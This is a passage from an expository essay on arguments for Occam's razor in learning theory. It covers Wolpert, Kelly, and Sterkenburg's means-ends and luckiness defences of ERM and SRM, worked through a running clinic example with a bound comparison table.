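Wolpert (1990), in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, tried to derive the razor from convergent guessing, the common expectation that guesses become more accurate on average as the number of examples grows. If convergent guessing holds, then so does Occam's razor for large enough samples, and under extra conditions the razor also implies convergent guessing. Wolpert does not prove either from first principles and thinks such a proof may be impossible, since both depend on the kinds of problems we meet in our universe.

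The result depends on an unusual definition of simplicity. Many weight settings of a neural network can reproduce the examples, and each makes a guess about a new case. On Wolpert's measure, the simplest guess is the one that occurs most often. If the average guess approaches the right answer as examples accumulate, the most common guess should approach it too. The result does not support a preference for short descriptions or few parameters, which Wolpert considers irrelevant to accuracy unless they affect the guesses. It also assumes that guesses improve with data. Wolpert later proved that guesses about cases outside the sample do not improve when averaged over all labellings.

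Kelly's argument, published in 2007, is about finding the true theory, not predicting well. Suppose that the clinic's labels are free of noise and that it wants to know how many intervals the disease occupies. As patients accumulate, the number of separate runs of 1s can only grow, until it reaches the true number. Someone who always answers with the number of runs so far changes their mind only when a new run appears. Someone who answers "two" after seeing a single run must eventually retreat to "one" if no second run turns up, or they would never find the truth when one is correct. They may then see a second run and have to return to "two", changing their mind twice where once would have been enough. In Kelly's phrase, the preference for simplicity keeps us on "the straightest possible path to the truth".

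The argument does not show that the simplest answer is probably right at any particular sample size. In the clinic's real problem, where labels are noisy, the number of runs keeps growing with the sample, so one can't simply count them. Kelly rejected the case for the razor from prediction error. He argued that the razor should help us choose the true theory, that overfitting is a danger only when the data are noisy, and that acting on a prediction may change the distribution it was based on. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on the scope of statistical learning theory. He also regards Kelly's justification as partly pragmatic, since finding the truth is an epistemic aim but finding it by a short route is a practical one.

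### Sterkenburg's means-ends argument

Kelly's field, formal learning theory, studies which aims a learner can achieve with which methods and assumptions. In a 2025 paper, Sterkenburg applies this approach to ERM, arguing that one should want a guarantee of coming close to the best rule in a class, whatever the distribution. Only a class of finite VC dimension provides this guarantee, and a lower VC dimension makes it stronger, so one should keep the class simple. Taken alone, this advice leads to a class with a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. The user therefore also has to use knowledge of the domain to choose a class rich enough to contain a good rule.

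The "no free lunch" theorems seem to threaten any such argument. Domingos used them to conclude that for every domain where a simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald replied to this kind of argument in 2021. ERM takes a class of rules as input. If the clinic chooses the class of single intervals, the result is one particular learning rule, which performs badly on some distribution. The guarantee, however, is that ERM comes close to the best rule in whichever class of finite VC dimension it is given. The two results are compatible because the best rule in the class may be a bad one.

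The relative justification gives up on justifying any class absolutely, whether simple or not. Sterkenburg defends it by appeal to philosophers such as Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi, who held that inquiry starts from beliefs we do not currently doubt and that the useful question is how to improve them. A doctor who already believes the disease occurs in a single range of x can use ERM to find that range.

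The 2026 paper extends the argument to SRM, for superclasses too rich for ERM. It has two premises:

- To have SRM's computable bound and its oracle inequality for such a superclass, one must trade fit for simplicity.
- One should aim to have these guarantees.

Sterkenburg concedes that the premise about trading fit for simplicity has a gap, because no theorem rules out another method with the same guarantees. If cross-validation turned out to perform very similarly to SRM, he would weaken the conclusion to the claim that one has to proceed only "as if" one were making the trade.

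Hold-out selection is a counterexample to the premise as stated. It has both kinds of guarantee without penalising larger classes, although it still fits each candidate within a restricted class. The guarantees therefore support using classes of limited capacity, as in the 2025 argument, more strongly than they support penalising complexity.

The premise that one should aim for the guarantees needs a defence too, because the oracle inequality is strong only if an early class contains a good rule. Sterkenburg defends the premise with a kind of reasoning that Grünwald calls luckiness. A user of SRM stands to gain a lot if an early class contains a good rule and to lose little if none does. Suppose a structure has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. The table compares SRM's bound on the excess risk with the bound for ERM in the largest class, with δ = 0.05.

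| VC dimension of the first class that contains the best rule | SRM's bound as a multiple of ERM's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

SRM gives a better bound for 95 of the 100 classes, and in the worst case its bound is 2% larger. The gain is smaller with few classes. With only two nested classes, half-planes (VC dimension 3) and rules with quadratic boundaries (VC dimension 6), the bound shrinks by 14% if a half-plane is best and grows by 4% otherwise.

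This does little to help an unlucky user who turned to SRM because ERM's bound for the whole superclass was useless. Sterkenburg replies that users can tell from the computable bound whether they have been lucky. If SRM returns a rule from an early class with a low empirical risk, they can rely on it. If the rule comes from an early class but has a high empirical risk, that class is unsuitable. If it comes from a late class, the structure probably did not match the problem. In both unlucky cases, he advises starting over.

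That advice has a drawback, because the guarantee does not cover a new structure that the clinic designs after seeing how the old one failed on the same patients. The clinic would need fresh patients, or a second structure that it had fixed in advance and given part of the allowed failure probability. A high empirical risk may also mean that no better structure exists, and the billion strips showed that the clinic may be unable to tell from the sample whether one does.

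Sterkenburg leaves for later work whether the advice to trade fit for simplicity still holds under double descent, where a much larger hypothesis class can do better without any complexity penalty.

The luckiness argument also works for any ordering of rules. Moving the director's favourite rule, which has ten intervals, to the front of the code sharply lowered its penalty and raised the penalty of every two-interval rule by only 0.0005. The clinic therefore gets a much better guarantee if the director is right, and one that is only slightly worse otherwise. This is a reason to put a few favourite rules early in the code, whether or not they have few intervals.
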